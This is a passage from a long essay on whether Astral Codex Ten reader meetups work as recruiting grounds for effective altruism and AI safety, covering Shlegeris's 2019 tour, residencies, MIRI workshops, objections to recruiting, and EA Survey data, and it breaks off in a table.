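A group's most important members are often the most tempted to leave. In New York, Murray left to run a visiting fellows programme at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Two other important members, Raymond Arnold and his friend Grace, had left for California by late 2017. In July 2018, Arnold used the title of a LessWrong post to urge organisers to replace themselves before they stopped.

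Evan Gaensbauer, then an organiser in Vancouver, collected similar stories from other cities and argued in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018) that Berkeley was taking the best people from local groups faster than those groups could replace them. Seattle lost at least half a dozen members in under two years, including organisers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. A generation of rationalists left Melbourne at once. Few people moved from Vancouver, largely because Canadians had trouble getting permanent residence in the United States. But some returned from visits to the Bay Area convinced that nothing as good was possible at home, and the group became demoralised.

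Mowshowitz, a member of the New York group, said in a comment that Gaensbauer quotes that Berkeley was actively destroying other communities. He said the departures had made New York's "outright collapse for years before recovering".

These accounts are mostly personal impressions. Gaensbauer heard about Melbourne largely from people who had moved to Berkeley, and he invited those still in Melbourne and Seattle to add their own views. The Seattle and Vancouver groups were also strained because many organisers and members had turned their attention to effective altruism, which had more money and a larger network. But effective altruism also helped the Seattle group recover, since the two communities there effectively merged. By 2018 the groups in New York, Seattle, Melbourne and Vancouver were all active again, but Gaensbauer had heard of others that collapsed completely and took years to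 recover, if they ever did.

The departures are good evidence that local groups supplied people to AI safety organisations, but Meetups Everywhere didn't cause any of them. Murray left New York almost three years before Alexander started the blog, and the Los Angeles members who went to MIRI had left by early 2016, before the 2017 round. In Los Angeles, Meetups Everywhere instead helped to refill a group whose core members had left to work on AI safety.

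By July 2022 Gaensbauer had stopped organising and changed his mind about much of this. *Changes in Community Dynamics* (Gaensbauer, 2022) suggested that effective altruism was now the reason for most moves to the Bay Area, and that people were coming from many more countries. He also sensed less resentment among rationalists elsewhere. As AI alignment came to seem more urgent, more of them accepted that people should work where companies were developing the most advanced AI.

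He still worried that local groups would lose organisers faster than they could find new ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, was telling grant applicants that community building was good preparation for other jobs, and many former organisers had gone on to work elsewhere in the movement. If too many left at once, their home cities might have nobody to recruit new people.

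A commenter in Philadelphia once argued that people who could stay motivated without a community should remain outside the Bay Area, so that other cities would still have ambitious people. The commenter was losing faith in this idea after too many ACX and effective altruist meetups where somebody said that free will is an illusion and trying to fix problems is pointless.

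## The case for recruiting at meetups, and the 2019 tour that tried it

By autumn 2019, MIRI had already hired staff from several local groups. That autumn Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, looked for more recruits at the blog's meetups. He joined part of Alexander's American tour, leading a group of effective altruists around the East Coast for five days.

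Shlegeris wrote about the trip twice in November 2019. *"EA residencies" as an outreach activity* reproduces the plan he had written beforehand and proposes a better way to do the same thing. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, where he took questions from the public, he counted the trip among the "weird things" he sometimes did for his job.

### Why talk to people in person

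Shlegeris starts by arguing that effective altruists have built up many arguments that nobody has written down clearly, and others that exist only in posts that are hard to find and assume a lot of background knowledge. Someone who knows the movement only through the internet will miss these arguments, however much they read.

The arguments people do publish are often only sketches. A short case for worrying about AI may persuade a reader that the idea deserves serious thought, but leave gaps that take much more thinking to fill. Shlegeris admitted that he sometimes forgot this and acted as if the sketch should have convinced people. He tended to notice the mistake when he argued with someone who had thought about the subject more than he had, and he hoped newer effective altruists would find the gaps in their own understanding the same way.

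He chose the blog's meetups because he wanted to talk to sceptics. He found that when intelligent people doubted one of his stranger beliefs, such as the importance of the risk from AI, they were often relying on something true that the arguments they had seen didn't address. A programmer might doubt that AI could be dangerous because every large system she has worked on breaks as soon as conditions change. She would be right about those systems, and an essay on how an AI might acquire bad goals wouldn't address her objection. An essay that dealt with every such objection would be extremely long, but somebody who works in the field can ask what hers is and spend an hour on that alone.

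This argument applies well to the blog's readers. Many have read about AI risk and effective altruism for years without joining anything, so a recruiter can discuss their objections without first explaining the basics. For readers outside the Bay Area, a meetup may also be the best chance to talk to someone who works on these problems.

Some people who had had such conversations agreed that they helped. Neel Nanda, then a Cambridge student, replied to Shlegeris that talking to committed effective altruists over the previous few months had had a major effect. Ideas that had seemed weird and abstract became something Nanda could imagine building a career around. Nanda admitted to a bias, as one of those people who much prefer talking to reading. Effective altruists often say in surveys that personal contact helped to get them involved, but people who have already joined the movement are not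 much like sceptics at a meetup.

The trip also didn't have to achieve much to be worth the time. If five people went (an invented number), five working days each would total 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work by one new recruit. By this reckoning the trip would be worthwhile if it persuaded one person to start useful work a couple of months sooner. But an hour of a recruiter's time may be worth far more than an hour of a beginner's. On the question thread, Shlegeris himself argued that experienced AI safety researchers are so much more productive than other people that they would probably do more good by focusing on their own research than by helping amateurs with theirs. He did think it worth spending a lot of time on a few very talented people, so the case for a tour depends on whether the visitors can find those people among the attendees.

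Conversation can also persuade people of things that aren't true. Shlegeris was unsure whether AI would become powerful gradually or suddenly. He felt persuaded that it would be gradual when he talked to Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, and somewhat persuaded that it would be sudden when he talked to many of his MIRI colleagues. If conversations could sway someone who worked on AI risk full time in both directions, one confident visitor at a meetup may sway a reader toward the visitor's own view.

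### Four aims in five days

Shlegeris set four aims for the trip:

1. To meet promising people at the blog's meetups and move them towards jobs in effective altruism.
2. To spend a few hours alone with promising newcomers to the movement, for example in student groups. He thought that 80,000 Hours found people who were excited about AI safety but didn't yet know much about it, and that they could learn a lot from somebody who had worked on it.
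3. To visit effective altruists who were "in holding", such as PhD students and people in well-paid tech jobs who gave away part of their salaries. He hoped they would become keener within a year or so, or that knowing more people in the Bay Area would help them spot good openings.
4. To swap arguments with people who were already deeply committed, which mattered less to him than the other three.

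Only the first aim depended on the blog's readers. The other three concerned people who were already effective altruists, and he could have found them through the movement's own groups. The trip could therefore have gone well overall even if the meetups had produced no recruits.

Before leaving, Shlegeris promised to write a post-mortem for anyone considering something similar. When someone asked about it on the question thread, he replied that he had written it but was holding off on publishing it. The post on residencies appeared that month, and he linked to it in reply. Its only report of the results is one sentence stating that his predictions mostly matched his impressions of what happened.

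That is weak evidence of success, because the same person made and judged the predictions, which were mostly reasons why talking to people might help. The post does not report how many people the group talked to at length, how many of them later applied for anything, or which of the four aims went best. It also came out weeks after the trip, too early to capture most career changes. Still, Shlegeris was positive enough to list another tour among the things he might do if he weren't at MIRI, though he acknowledged that the trip's main fault was being rushed.

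The group spent less than 24 hours in each city, so anyone who was busy that day missed them. Jessica McCurdy, an organiser of Yale's effective altruist group, replied to Shlegeris that she believed most of the visitors had left after about an hour, and that several of her members would have benefited from meeting them but weren't free then. The argument for going had been that a few hours of discussion could resolve an objection, but the meetups were also poorly suited to long conversations. Alexander, whose presence drew several times the usual crowds, wrote on Slate Star Codex that he met a lot of people for about three minutes each. The visitors were less famous than he was and presumably had longer with people.

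Some attendees had also come to persuade others. Michael Johnson, who ran a small institute studying consciousness, recalled a good chat about its research at the Boston meetup. One of the visitors apparently first heard there about a theory of brain activity that the institute was using, and thought it promising. Johnson later cited the conversation when defending the institute on the question thread against Shlegeris, who thought its work looked "crankish".

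### A month instead of a day

Shlegeris concluded that a "residency" would probably be more efficient than a tour. Someone who works for an effective altruist organisation would spend about a month in another region, doing their normal job during the day and meeting people in the evenings.

In Shlegeris's example, Alice stays mostly in Boston with effective altruists she wants to get to know. She goes to meetups and parties, perhaps persuades people to host a few extra ones, and spends a weekend in New York and a few days at Yale or somewhere similar. Shlegeris recommended visiting a place twice, so that on the second visit she can meet the people suggested by those she met on the first.

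The main advantage of a longer stay is more choice about when to talk to people. A visitor who wants 20 hours of conversation in a city can pick the best 20 hours in a ten-day stay, whereas someone on a tour has to take whatever hours are available in one day. Travel costs are also spread over more conversations. If Alice talks to people for only a few hours a day, she may be able to use time she would have spent socialising anyway, and lose little of her working week.

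A residency has drawbacks too. Alice may sleep badly, have a poor desk, or lose touch with colleagues whose work depends on being in the same room. Shlegeris suggested hotels, a large monitor and a rented office, but most people don't like being away from home for long. Nanda wondered whether video calls with people outside the main cities would provide much of the benefit with far less trouble. They might for people who are already interested, but a sceptical reader of the blog has no particular reason to book a call with an effective altruist, and may be happy to argue with one at a meetup.

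A conversation can also remove only some of the obstacles to changing careers. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford's effective altruist group for two years, listed six obstacles in reply to Shlegeris. A knowledgeable visitor could probably correct a misunderstanding, explain which skills the work requires, or suggest a next step. The visitor would find it much harder to help people who felt that changing jobs meant giving up too much, or who wanted in theory to do such work but in practice preferred other things. Changing their minds would take a lot of time, and Jeyapragasan wasn't sure how much a residency could help.

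### Visitors who seem arrogant or odd

Nanda worried that an outsider from a bigger community might come across as patronising, arrogant or weird. The risk might be worse abroad, since someone with good social skills in the Bay Area could seem very forward in Britain, where people may be less used to requests for a private conversation. Shlegeris thought this concern was crucial and quoted it in the post.

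McCurdy had seen something like it happen. Many members of the Yale group had no background in the rationalist community, and some had had poor experiences with rationalist effective altruists from the Bay Area. She thought the right visitor could avoid this by talking to the group's leaders beforehand, though she doubted how much people can adapt their personality to a new place. The danger may be smaller at a reader meetup, since the blog's readers are probably more used to rationalist manners than Yale students are. It is probably greatest for the people Alexander's welcoming sentence is mainly meant to attract, who already worry about not fitting in.

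Another danger was that people would mistake one visitor's views for those of the whole movement. Shlegeris thought visitors should make clear that they spoke only for themselves, which would also leave them free to share unusual opinions. McCurdy agreed, but feared that members who had never met a professional effective altruist would generalise anyway, especially from a bad encounter.

Nanda doubted that a disclaimer would be enough. Nanda had needed several conversations with thoughtful people who disagreed with one another to really feel that committed effective altruists differ on important points. Someone who has talked to only one person can easily adopt that person's view, particularly if that person has thought about the subject far more. Nanda suggested that visitors present the best case for positions they don't hold and recommend good writing by people on the other side.

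Shlegeris and those who replied had several other practical suggestions:

- A visitor could travel with someone whose social skills complement their own, and ask locals they already know how the visit is going.
- Local organisers could make introductions, since people who would benefit from a conversation may be too shy to ask or may think they aren't impressive enough.
- If nobody knows what to talk about, careers are an easy subject.
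- Effective altruists who are travelling anyway could tell the local group, which could then arrange a meetup. Manuel Allgaier, who coordinated the Berlin group, thought this would reduce the risk of seeming arrogant, because the visitor would come by invitation.

Allgaier was keen to have visitors because most of Berlin's most engaged effective altruists had left to work for organisations in Britain or the United States. Visitors might make up for some of this loss, but if they recruited well, more of the city's best members would leave.

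### The Penn residency

The best-documented residency took place at the University of Pennsylvania in September 2021. *Penn EA Residency Takeaways* (Kwa, 2021) describes how Kwa and another student, Sydney, spent three weeks reviving the university's dormant effective altruist group. They worked about 300 hours in total, much of it at a table in a busy part of campus, where they collected about 900 email addresses. They also held about 20 one-hour conversations with students, and finished with a weekend retreat for some 30 organisers from the region, about eight of them from Penn.

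By November the group had six organisers, about 30 people in its introductory course and about 20 at its weekly dinners. Kwa estimated that the residency had put the group about four months ahead. He reasoned that student organisers working a combined 30 hours a week would have needed ten weeks to do 300 hours of work, and that he and Sydney had been more efficient. He warned that the group could still fold within the year, which would make the post "look very silly".

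In 2022 a reader from Philadelphia commented that there was no sign of the Penn group, and Kwa confirmed that it had basically ceased to exist. One or two of its roughly six active members had drifted away or become too busy. Three others had dropped out of Penn, two to search for talented people for the wider movement and one to train for more direct work. The last potential organiser was a full-time student, fairly new to effective altruism, who couldn't run the group alone. Kwa admitted that he, Sydney and the student organiser Ashley Lin had stopped thinking about Penn when they left, and that one of them should have kept in touch with the remaining organisers every week.

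The residency failed within a year as an attempt to build a lasting group, but it may have done rather well as recruitment, since three of about six people went on to work for the movement or prepare to. Kwa thought the three were probably doing more good than they could have done at Penn. The residency doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because Lin, one of the three, already knew Sydney, was on a gap year and had about 20 hours a week to spare.

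That head start may also explain why Penn went better than other universities that year. Lin, in *All of Ashley Lin's Comments + Replies*, called the residency quite successful but warned against putting too much weight on it. Organisers from Stanford had tried the same thing elsewhere on the East Coast, mostly with poorer results. Some of those visits were very short, lasting a week at Princeton and a couple of days at Georgetown. Lin thought a residency should go ahead only if the visitors had already found a promising local organiser who wanted to learn from them. Lin also thought visitors helped most by getting organisers excited and introducing them to other people, because competent students could do most of the practical work themselves.

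The Penn residency is only a loose test of what Shlegeris proposed. Kwa and Sydney worked on the group more or less full time, while in his proposal Alice would keep her job and go out in the evenings. Kwa and Sydney were also looking for undergraduates, many of whom had never heard of effective altruism, while Shlegeris wanted to talk to people who had heard the arguments and weren't convinced. They had little contact with rationalists, though they once drove to New York's rationalist meetup and once ran their campus table under the name "Penn Rationality". The residency does support Shlegeris's claim that a long stay allows much more conversation than a one-day visit, but it offers little evidence on whether such conversations win over sceptics.

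### Where a recruit could go next

Shlegeris could send technically minded people to AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a workshop series for which he handled admissions. MIRI ran the series with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. The workshops lasted four and a half days and were free to participants, with travel covered. MIRI typically drew its new hires and job-trial candidates from them, and planned ten for 2020 after running eight in 2019 (MIRI, 2019). According to CFAR (2019), the workshops were designed to recruit and train programmers for alignment research and took up about a third of CFAR's staff time. With about 15 participants each, the 2019 workshops had room for roughly 120 people.

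Other programmes suited people who were further along. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) advertised a retreat of just over two weeks for mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in alignment, including several days of research with MIRI staff. MIRI also paid people to study machine learning for three months. By November 2019 it had given three of these grants, all to people Shlegeris had come across while recruiting. Of the two who had finished, one had found a job in AI safety, and the other had taken a data science job and hoped to work on safety later.

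MIRI hired about five engineers in the year before the question thread, though it had expected to hire around ten, and Shlegeris had come to think it should be pickier. A successful tour might therefore have produced no hires at MIRI, though it could still have sent people to other employers. The programmes also offered little to readers interested in policy, because the workshops were mainly for programmers at the time. Shlegeris said he would like to open them to people without technical backgrounds.

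One unsuccessful applicant's account, *AIRCS Workshop*, shows how recruiting can spoil an otherwise friendly event. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to it and named its author as the logician Arthur Milchior. Milchior writes that he did a paid two-day programming project for MIRI and then flew to California for the workshop. Participants were encouraged to talk openly about their feelings, which he found extremely awkward in front of people who were deciding whether to hire him. A few days after the workshop, MIRI turned him down for the time being.

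Shlegeris replied that Milchior was a very good programmer who didn't have enough background in AI safety, and that MIRI had invited him as a gamble. He agreed that mixing a workshop with a job interview was awkward, and said he tried to deal with it by being open with applicants. Anna Salamon of CFAR added that recruiting for MIRI was only part of the workshop's purpose, and that the organisers hoped participants would go into many different AI safety careers. Milchior was still glad he had gone. A blog reader recruited at a meetup could easily have the same gap in background. The awkwardness might be worse at a meetup, since most people there think they have come for a chat, while workshop applicants at least know that someone is assessing them.

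Salamon was also careful about how she raised AI risk, because some people find it very distressing once they take it seriously. She usually left the details until someone wanted to hear them, and tried to let people absorb the subject at their own pace. A recruiter at a meetup could do the same by saying where they work and waiting for questions.

### Recruiting since the tour

Shlegeris, who led the tour, later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, which does AI safety research, and a manager of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, according to his website. Kwa had named that fund as a possible source of money for residencies, which would do work similar to the tour's.

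By 2022 some of the movement's recruiters were losing interest in general-purpose local groups. Kwa described a shift towards searching for exceptional people worldwide, including in India and Brazil, and towards single-subject reading groups, most often on AI safety, at a few leading universities. Recruiters also increasingly favoured retreats and workshops over weekly discussion courses, because people could talk for longer and meet others from several universities. Retreats provide the long conversations Shlegeris wanted, but mostly to people who have already shown an interest.

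Alexander has recruited on the blog, for example by inviting students to start AI safety groups. He has given a more modest purpose for the meetups, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that he advertised them so that irregular attendees could come and new readers could hear about them. Individual hosts can go further, as the Copenhagen host did by making AI risk the theme.

MIRI's planned march on Washington depends on 100,000 sign-ups, so it can include anyone willing to come, whereas an employer that hires five engineers a year can ignore nearly everyone at a meetup. Even so, if everyone who came to a meetup in spring 2026 signed up, they would probably make up only about 3% of the 100,000.

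## The case against treating meetups as a recruiting ground

Many of the blog's readers don't identify with the movements that might recruit them. In the blog's 2017 survey, 50% of respondents said they did not identify with LessWrong, and 54% said the same of effective altruism. These figures matter most to people who go to meetups for company and don't want anyone to use them for another purpose. Other critics don't mind recruiting as such, but think the meetups supply people who are too alike or worry that AI safety will come to share the blog's reputation.

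### Readers who come for the company

The 50% and 54% of respondents who rejected each label add up to 104%, so at least 4% rejected both, and as many as 50% may have. Some of these readers may still agree with the ideas, and may give to malaria charities or worry about AI. The respondents were also readers in general, and people who go to meetups may identify with the movements more. Still, *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* uses the figures to argue that a meetup for the blog's readers has different needs from a rationalist one. A recruiter could instead see the same figures as a reason to recruit at meetups, since people who already identify with effective altruism don't need recruiting.

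Attendees often say they like meetups for the other people. Paul Brinkley wrote in a Slate Star Codex comment that he expected the Washington, DC group to include people with unusual combinations of views who could discuss hot-button issues without yelling, and that he was never disappointed. He usually brought good food and a board game. Members of the group also went on to organise games, museum visits and short hikes. Boston Astral Codex Meetup describes its events as mostly very informal, with an occasional lecture or small workshop.

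In Leipzig, only three of the 23 people in the group's chat came to the spring 2026 meetup, and all three were regulars, so a recruiter would have found no newcomers. The three seem to have enjoyed themselves. One of them reported on Astral Codex Ten that they had practised stilt-walking, played on a trampoline and "discussed AI risk like proper ACX people".

Skyler, the coordinator, writes on LessWrong as Screwtape. In *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*, he recalls asking himself what he wanted from the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup, a large yearly gathering he runs. He wanted people to make friends and learn rationality, aims that have nothing to do with careers. In his opening speech he sent everyone off three times to introduce themselves to a stranger, and the third time they also had to ask the stranger for the formula for Bayes' rule.

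Skyler wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he dreams of having one of the blog's meetups in every country and every American state. The spring 2026 round reached 31 states, and he thought that slightly more than twenty states had meetups more often than twice a year. Someone mainly interested in recruits would be unlikely to set that goal, because they would do better to concentrate on a few universities and technology hubs, as some of effective altruism's recruiters were doing by 2022.

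Recruiting could make meetups less pleasant even if the recruiter is polite. A recruiter with one evening in a city has to decide quickly who is promising, and will then spend more time with a talented programmer than with the programmer's bored friend. People may notice this, and once they suspect that a friendly stranger is assessing them, they may find it harder to trust friendliness, even from people who only want to chat.

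The effect could build up over time. A commenter on Screwtape's post pointed out that the kind of meetup shapes which attendees become regulars. If a group spends most evenings on AI careers, people who want to talk about medicine or novels will probably stop coming, and those who stay will make the next newcomer feel even more out of place. The organiser who worried in 2017 about rationalists putting newcomers off had this sort of change in mind. Several other organisers that year already had trouble with large gaps in knowledge, because some attendees had just discovered the blog, or had come with a friend and never read it, while others had belonged to the community for years.

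These were predictions and impressions. The organisers didn't count how many newcomers left because of rationalists or recruiters, and newcomers leave for many other reasons. But if the fear is right, heavy recruiting would slowly reduce the supply of people who haven't joined anything yet, which is what makes meetups attractive to recruiters.

### Cities with too few people for separate groups

Boston can solve this by having one group for socializing and another for effective altruism, but *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* notes that some places have too few interested people for any of the groups to function easily alone.

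Organisers in such places often combine their audiences. For the spring 2025 round, the Istanbul host ran the reader meetup jointly with the local effective altruism group and welcomed readers, effective altruists and people in AI safety, according to the listing on Astral Codex Ten. The organiser of ACX Toledo started it in 2018 as a general rationalist group, gathered members but held no meetups, and renamed it in 2023 after Alexander called for hosts. The group's description still invites people interested in LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI as well as readers of the blog.

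Some readers will travel a long way for a meetup. One reader told Astral Codex Ten about meeting someone in Denver who had driven 164 kilometres from Cheyenne, Wyoming. Someone who travels that far can't easily switch to another group if the conversation turns into a pitch. In a big city, readers who dislike recruiting can go elsewhere and recruiters can hold their own events, but in a small city the same few people have to share one group or have none.

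Joint groups still have advantages for someone who only wants company. Effective altruists and rationalists may be the only people willing to book a table every month, and a reader may prefer a meetup with some talk of charity to no meetup at all. The host can at least say in the announcement who is organising it, as the Istanbul host did.

### Alexander's separate list for effective altruism

Alexander did recruit through meetups in August 2026, but he gave those meetups their own name and list. In Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, he asked readers to host effective altruist gatherings at universities. His partner was the Network for EA Support and Training (Nest), which helps start effective altruist groups at American colleges. He explained that newly rich AI workers were giving the movement plenty of money, but it now lacked talented, motivated people who could turn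 that money into results, so it had asked him to find some.

Astral Codex Ten listed 79 effective altruism meetups at universities in 15 countries. Alexander published the list shortly before the autumn round of reader meetups and told hosts to bring a sign reading "EA MEETUP". Attendees didn't have to consider themselves effective altruists, but they could see from the sign who had invited them. This fits with what he had written that spring, that he preferred the reader meetups to be social groups rather than activist ones.

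Yet Alexander also preferred social groups for the college meetups, whose whole purpose was to bring people into effective altruism. He asked established groups for a fun event with "at most a five minute recruitment pitch". He asked groups that mainly taught a set course to hold a separate social event, so that newcomers wouldn't have to join in week three of an eight-week syllabus. He evidently thinks people are more likely to join after a fun event than after a lecture. The organisers of a relaxed meetup may therefore still be hoping for recruits.

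The two kinds of meetup also share people. The Florida Atlantic University meetup was affiliated with both Miami's effective altruism group and its reader group, and the host at Florida International University planned to hold an ACX sign. Alexander told volunteers that they could turn a successful event into a group under any name they liked. Separate lists clarify each event's purpose, but a student who attends both kinds may meet the same people with the same hopes.

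### Recruits who are too alike

The objection about narrowness assumes that recruiting at meetups works. If AI safety organisations hire many of the blog's readers, many of their staff will have read the same essays and have similar training, and they may overlook the same mistakes. They will also tend to recommend their friends for jobs, so the next hires may be even more alike. AI policy in particular needs people who understand legislatures and can win over officials with no interest in rationalism.

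The meetups in the 2017 round drew a narrow group of people. At the five meetups, out of 65, that reported on gender, between 78% and 100% of attendees were men. Most attendees across the round were roughly 20 to 35 years old, and 30% of the blog's readers were programmers. The gender sample is small and the figures are old, but the gender balance looked similar to the readership's, so the imbalance seems to have come mostly from the blog rather than from the meetups themselves.

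People in effective altruism have also worried about rationalists' manners. Jessica McCurdy, for instance, was concerned about how Yale's members would react to rationalist visitors from the Bay Area. If many of the movement's recruits come from meetups, outsiders may encounter those manners more often and conclude that the movement isn't for them.

Anyone can come to a meetup, but the invitation mostly reaches readers of the blog. Local hosts repeat Alexander's open invitation, which begins "If you're reading this", as Liebowitz (2026) did for a summer meetup in Northampton, Massachusetts. This can make the meetups as varied as the readership, but no more so unless readers bring friends or partners.

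Organisers have tried to attract more women. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one group that wanted more women to attend asked what had worked elsewhere. One answer was to advertise more, since the readership is so heavily male. Another was to find a woman who would like to run a meetup and a second who would promise to attend, and let them choose the topics. The person who suggested this knew of several groups with relatively many women, where the main organiser was a woman.

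Alexander found that in 2019 the ratio of women to men was already almost twice as high among organisers as in his reader survey, and when he asked for someone to start a group in a new city, a woman usually volunteered. But women could still be a small minority of organisers. If one reader in ten were a woman (an invented figure), doubling the ratio would make about 18% of organisers women. Groups run by women may also attract more women for reasons unrelated to who runs them, such as being in a city where more women read the blog.

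Alexander suggested that closer ties with effective altruism might ease the shortage of people willing to organise meetups, because effective altruism has more women. Joint events could also make the crowd more varied by bringing in more women. But they would bring in effective altruists, whom some readers who come for company would rather avoid, and meetups could end up with fewer people who have never thought of joining a movement.

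Defenders of recruiting also argue that a narrow source is worth having alongside others. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for August 2026* (2026) compares the meetups to the remote forests where straight trees grow, and treats them as a way to find talented people whom nobody has heard of. The worldwide meetups have also been cheap, costing less than $200,000 a year, while EA Global, the movement's main conference series, costs about $2 million per event and takes place about three times a year. The meetups therefore cost less than a thirtieth as much, though these figures don't measure the cost per recruit.

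In a comment on *Consider Participating in ACX Meetups Everywhere* (2022), an organiser in Houston wrote that the meetup rounds had helped to find people interested in effective altruism, whom the organiser then introduced to someone already running a group there. The organiser called this a single anecdote and hoped to repeat it in Norfolk, Virginia. Passing on a contact barely affects the other guests, and it gives the effective altruism group people it might not have found itself.

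The number of places determines whether people from meetups join in addition to others or instead of them. A local discussion group can take an extra member without turning anyone away, but when an employer such as MIRI, which hired about five engineers in a year, hires a blog reader, it has one less place for everyone else. Meetups do not reduce the variety of its hires if staff keep looking just as hard elsewhere, but recruiters have limited time and are tempted to spend it where people already understand the arguments.

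### Sharing the blog's reputation

AI safety could also suffer from its connection with one writer. A 2021 *New York Times* article on the blog drew attention to what Alexander had written about race and feminism, and he replied that it misrepresented his views. The article wasn't about recruiting at meetups, but a government adviser who first heard about AI risk in such an article might dismiss the subject along with the blog. A researcher recruited at a meetup might have to explain the connection for years.

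The conversations people enjoy at meetups can make this worse. In 2017, some attendees were reluctant to have controversial political discussions in public, and *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* suggests finding a more private venue for them. In Kitchener-Waterloo, jenn sometimes makes such disputes the topic of a meetup. Brinkley valued this sort of conversation. A guest who overhears one remark out of context may form a very different impression, and could associate it with any AI safety organisation that recruits there.

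No AI safety organisation supervises the meetups either, so anyone who recruits through them depends on the behaviour of nearly 200 volunteer hosts. Skyler alone handles complaints too serious for local organisers, but according to Slime Mold Time Mold, he has had no funding in 2026 and can do only slightly more than send standard replies.

However, keeping recruiters away from the meetups wouldn't do much to separate AI safety from the blog. Alexander often blogs about AI risk, helped to write *AI 2027* and has openly recruited for effective altruism, so critics can make the connection without hearing of a meetup. His reputation also helps with readers who trust him, who are the most likely to come to meetups. The objection is much stronger against relying on the blog for most of a field's staff than against talking to its readers at all.

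### What the disagreement depends on

The case for recruiting at meetups assumes that the blog brings people into effective altruism and AI safety. So does the complaint that recruiting there makes these movements narrower, because a source of very few people can't make a movement much more uniform. People who go to meetups for company can object to recruiters whether or not the assumption is true.

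Supporters and critics also need to know whether the people who join go on to work in these fields. A reader may join effective altruism, give away a tenth of a programmer's salary and keep the same job for life. That could do a lot of good, but it would add nobody to AI safety research or policy. If this is the usual outcome, the blog isn't bringing many people into AI safety work, whether or not they are alike.

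It is also unclear whether meetups influence readers' choices beyond what the blog already does. Slime Mold Time Mold thinks meetups are well worth funding but admits that their effect is a little hard to distinguish from that of the blog as a whole. If readers would make the same choices at home, Alexander can recruit in his posts and recruiters can leave the meetups alone, though this would lose potential recruits if those choices often depend on a conversation.

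Effective altruist funding could push the coordinator toward recruiting. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund that supports longtermist work, paid for the coordinator's job in 2023 and 2024, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for nine months of 2025. Slime Mold Time Mold would like such a fund to pay for several years at a time, or the Centre for Effective Altruism to employ the coordinator. A funder hoping for recruits will reasonably want to know how many there were, and a coordinator who has to report the number may start to plan for recruitment. Skyler's stated aims suggest that this hasn't happened so far.

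Whether to recruit at a social group is a question of values, which survey data cannot settle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that recruiters at each round persuaded ten people to take up useful AI safety work and spoiled the evening for a hundred others. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may readily accept that trade. One of the hundred may reply that they came to make friends and never agreed to it. Screwtape advises organisers to tell attendees, as well as they can, what they are signing up for. That would let this person stay at home, or choose another meetup if their city has one.

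## Whether the blog brought readers into effective altruism

The best evidence comes from the EA Survey, in which Rethink Priorities asks effective altruists how they found the movement. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through the blog, and 25.4% said the blog was important in getting them involved. Those are high figures for one writer, but Alexander had asked his readers to take the survey. Excluding respondents who reached the survey through the blog, the figures fall to 4.6% and 16.8%.

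### How the survey finds people

There is no list of effective altruists to sample from at random, so the EA Survey team asks websites, newsletters and local groups to share a link, and counts whoever responds. McGeoch and Hurford describe contacting more than 300 people and groups for the 2017 survey in *EA Survey 2017 Series*. Each link had a tag that recorded where a respondent came from. McGeoch and Hurford trusted the tags more than respondents' memories, because only 73% of those who arrived through the EA Newsletter's link said they had heard about the survey there.

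*Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited people who broadly identified with effective altruism or were at all engaged with its community, "however loosely". The main section took about ten minutes, and one respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity. People who only read an occasional article about effective altruism have little reason to spend ten minutes on a survey, so it probably reaches a much smaller share of them than of people who work for the movement.

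Pollsters often correct this kind of imbalance by giving less weight to answers from groups that are more common in the poll than in the country. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that this won't work for the EA Survey because nobody knows the movement's real make-up. The best the team can do is leave out respondents from one source or another and see how much the results change. *2024 version of the EA Survey*, a plan for that year's survey posted on the charitable funding site Manifund, promised checks of this kind.

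McGeoch and Hurford illustrated the problem with an invented example. In it, the blog has 500 effective altruist readers, all men, and a Facebook group has 1,000 members, all women. If 400 of the men and 100 of the women take the survey, 80% of respondents are men, although men make up a third of the movement. Similarly, if the blog's readers are unusually likely to take the survey, the results will exaggerate how many people the blog introduced to effective altruism.

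The two also compared their respondents with those of a survey of about 5,500 of the blog's readers from two months earlier. The effective altruists in the two surveys were similar on many demographic questions, although those in the EA Survey gave slightly more to charity and earned slightly less. The EA Survey therefore seems to have reached a fairly typical group of the blog's effective altruists, but the comparison doesn't show whether it overrepresented them.

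### The two questions

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* gives the wording of both questions. The first is "How did you first hear about Effective Altruism?", and respondents choose one source from a list. The second asks which factors were important in "getting you into" effective altruism or in changing what they did, and respondents can choose as many as they like. In 2024 people typically chose three. The blog's first-heard share is the percentage of respondents who choose it on the first question, and its importance share is the percentage who choose it on the second.

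The first question depends on memory. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford, who analysed the 2017 answers, pointed out that people may have to recall events from five or more years ago, and may have come across the movement in several places within a short time. Of the 35 people who chose the blog and added details in 2019, a fifth mentioned LessWrong, some because they weren't sure which of the two had come first.

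The options also overlap, since someone who first read about effective altruism on Astral Codex Ten could choose either the blog or "book, article, or blog post". This probably makes little difference, because only about six of the 220 people who gave details under the broader option in 2024 named Alexander.

Moss's *EA Survey 2019* reports that 17% of those 35 people, or about six, named the post "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable" in their comments. In that post, Alexander argues that people who feel they can never do enough good can reasonably settle on giving a tenth of their income to effective charities. No other post came up more than once. The comments give some idea of what readers responded to, but six people are too few to represent everyone the blog introduced to effective altruism.

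### The blog's share from 2018 to 2024

In most years about one respondent in twenty had first heard of effective altruism through the blog. The table compares its first-heard share with those of three other sources:

| Survey | The blog | Personal contact | 80,000 Hours | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
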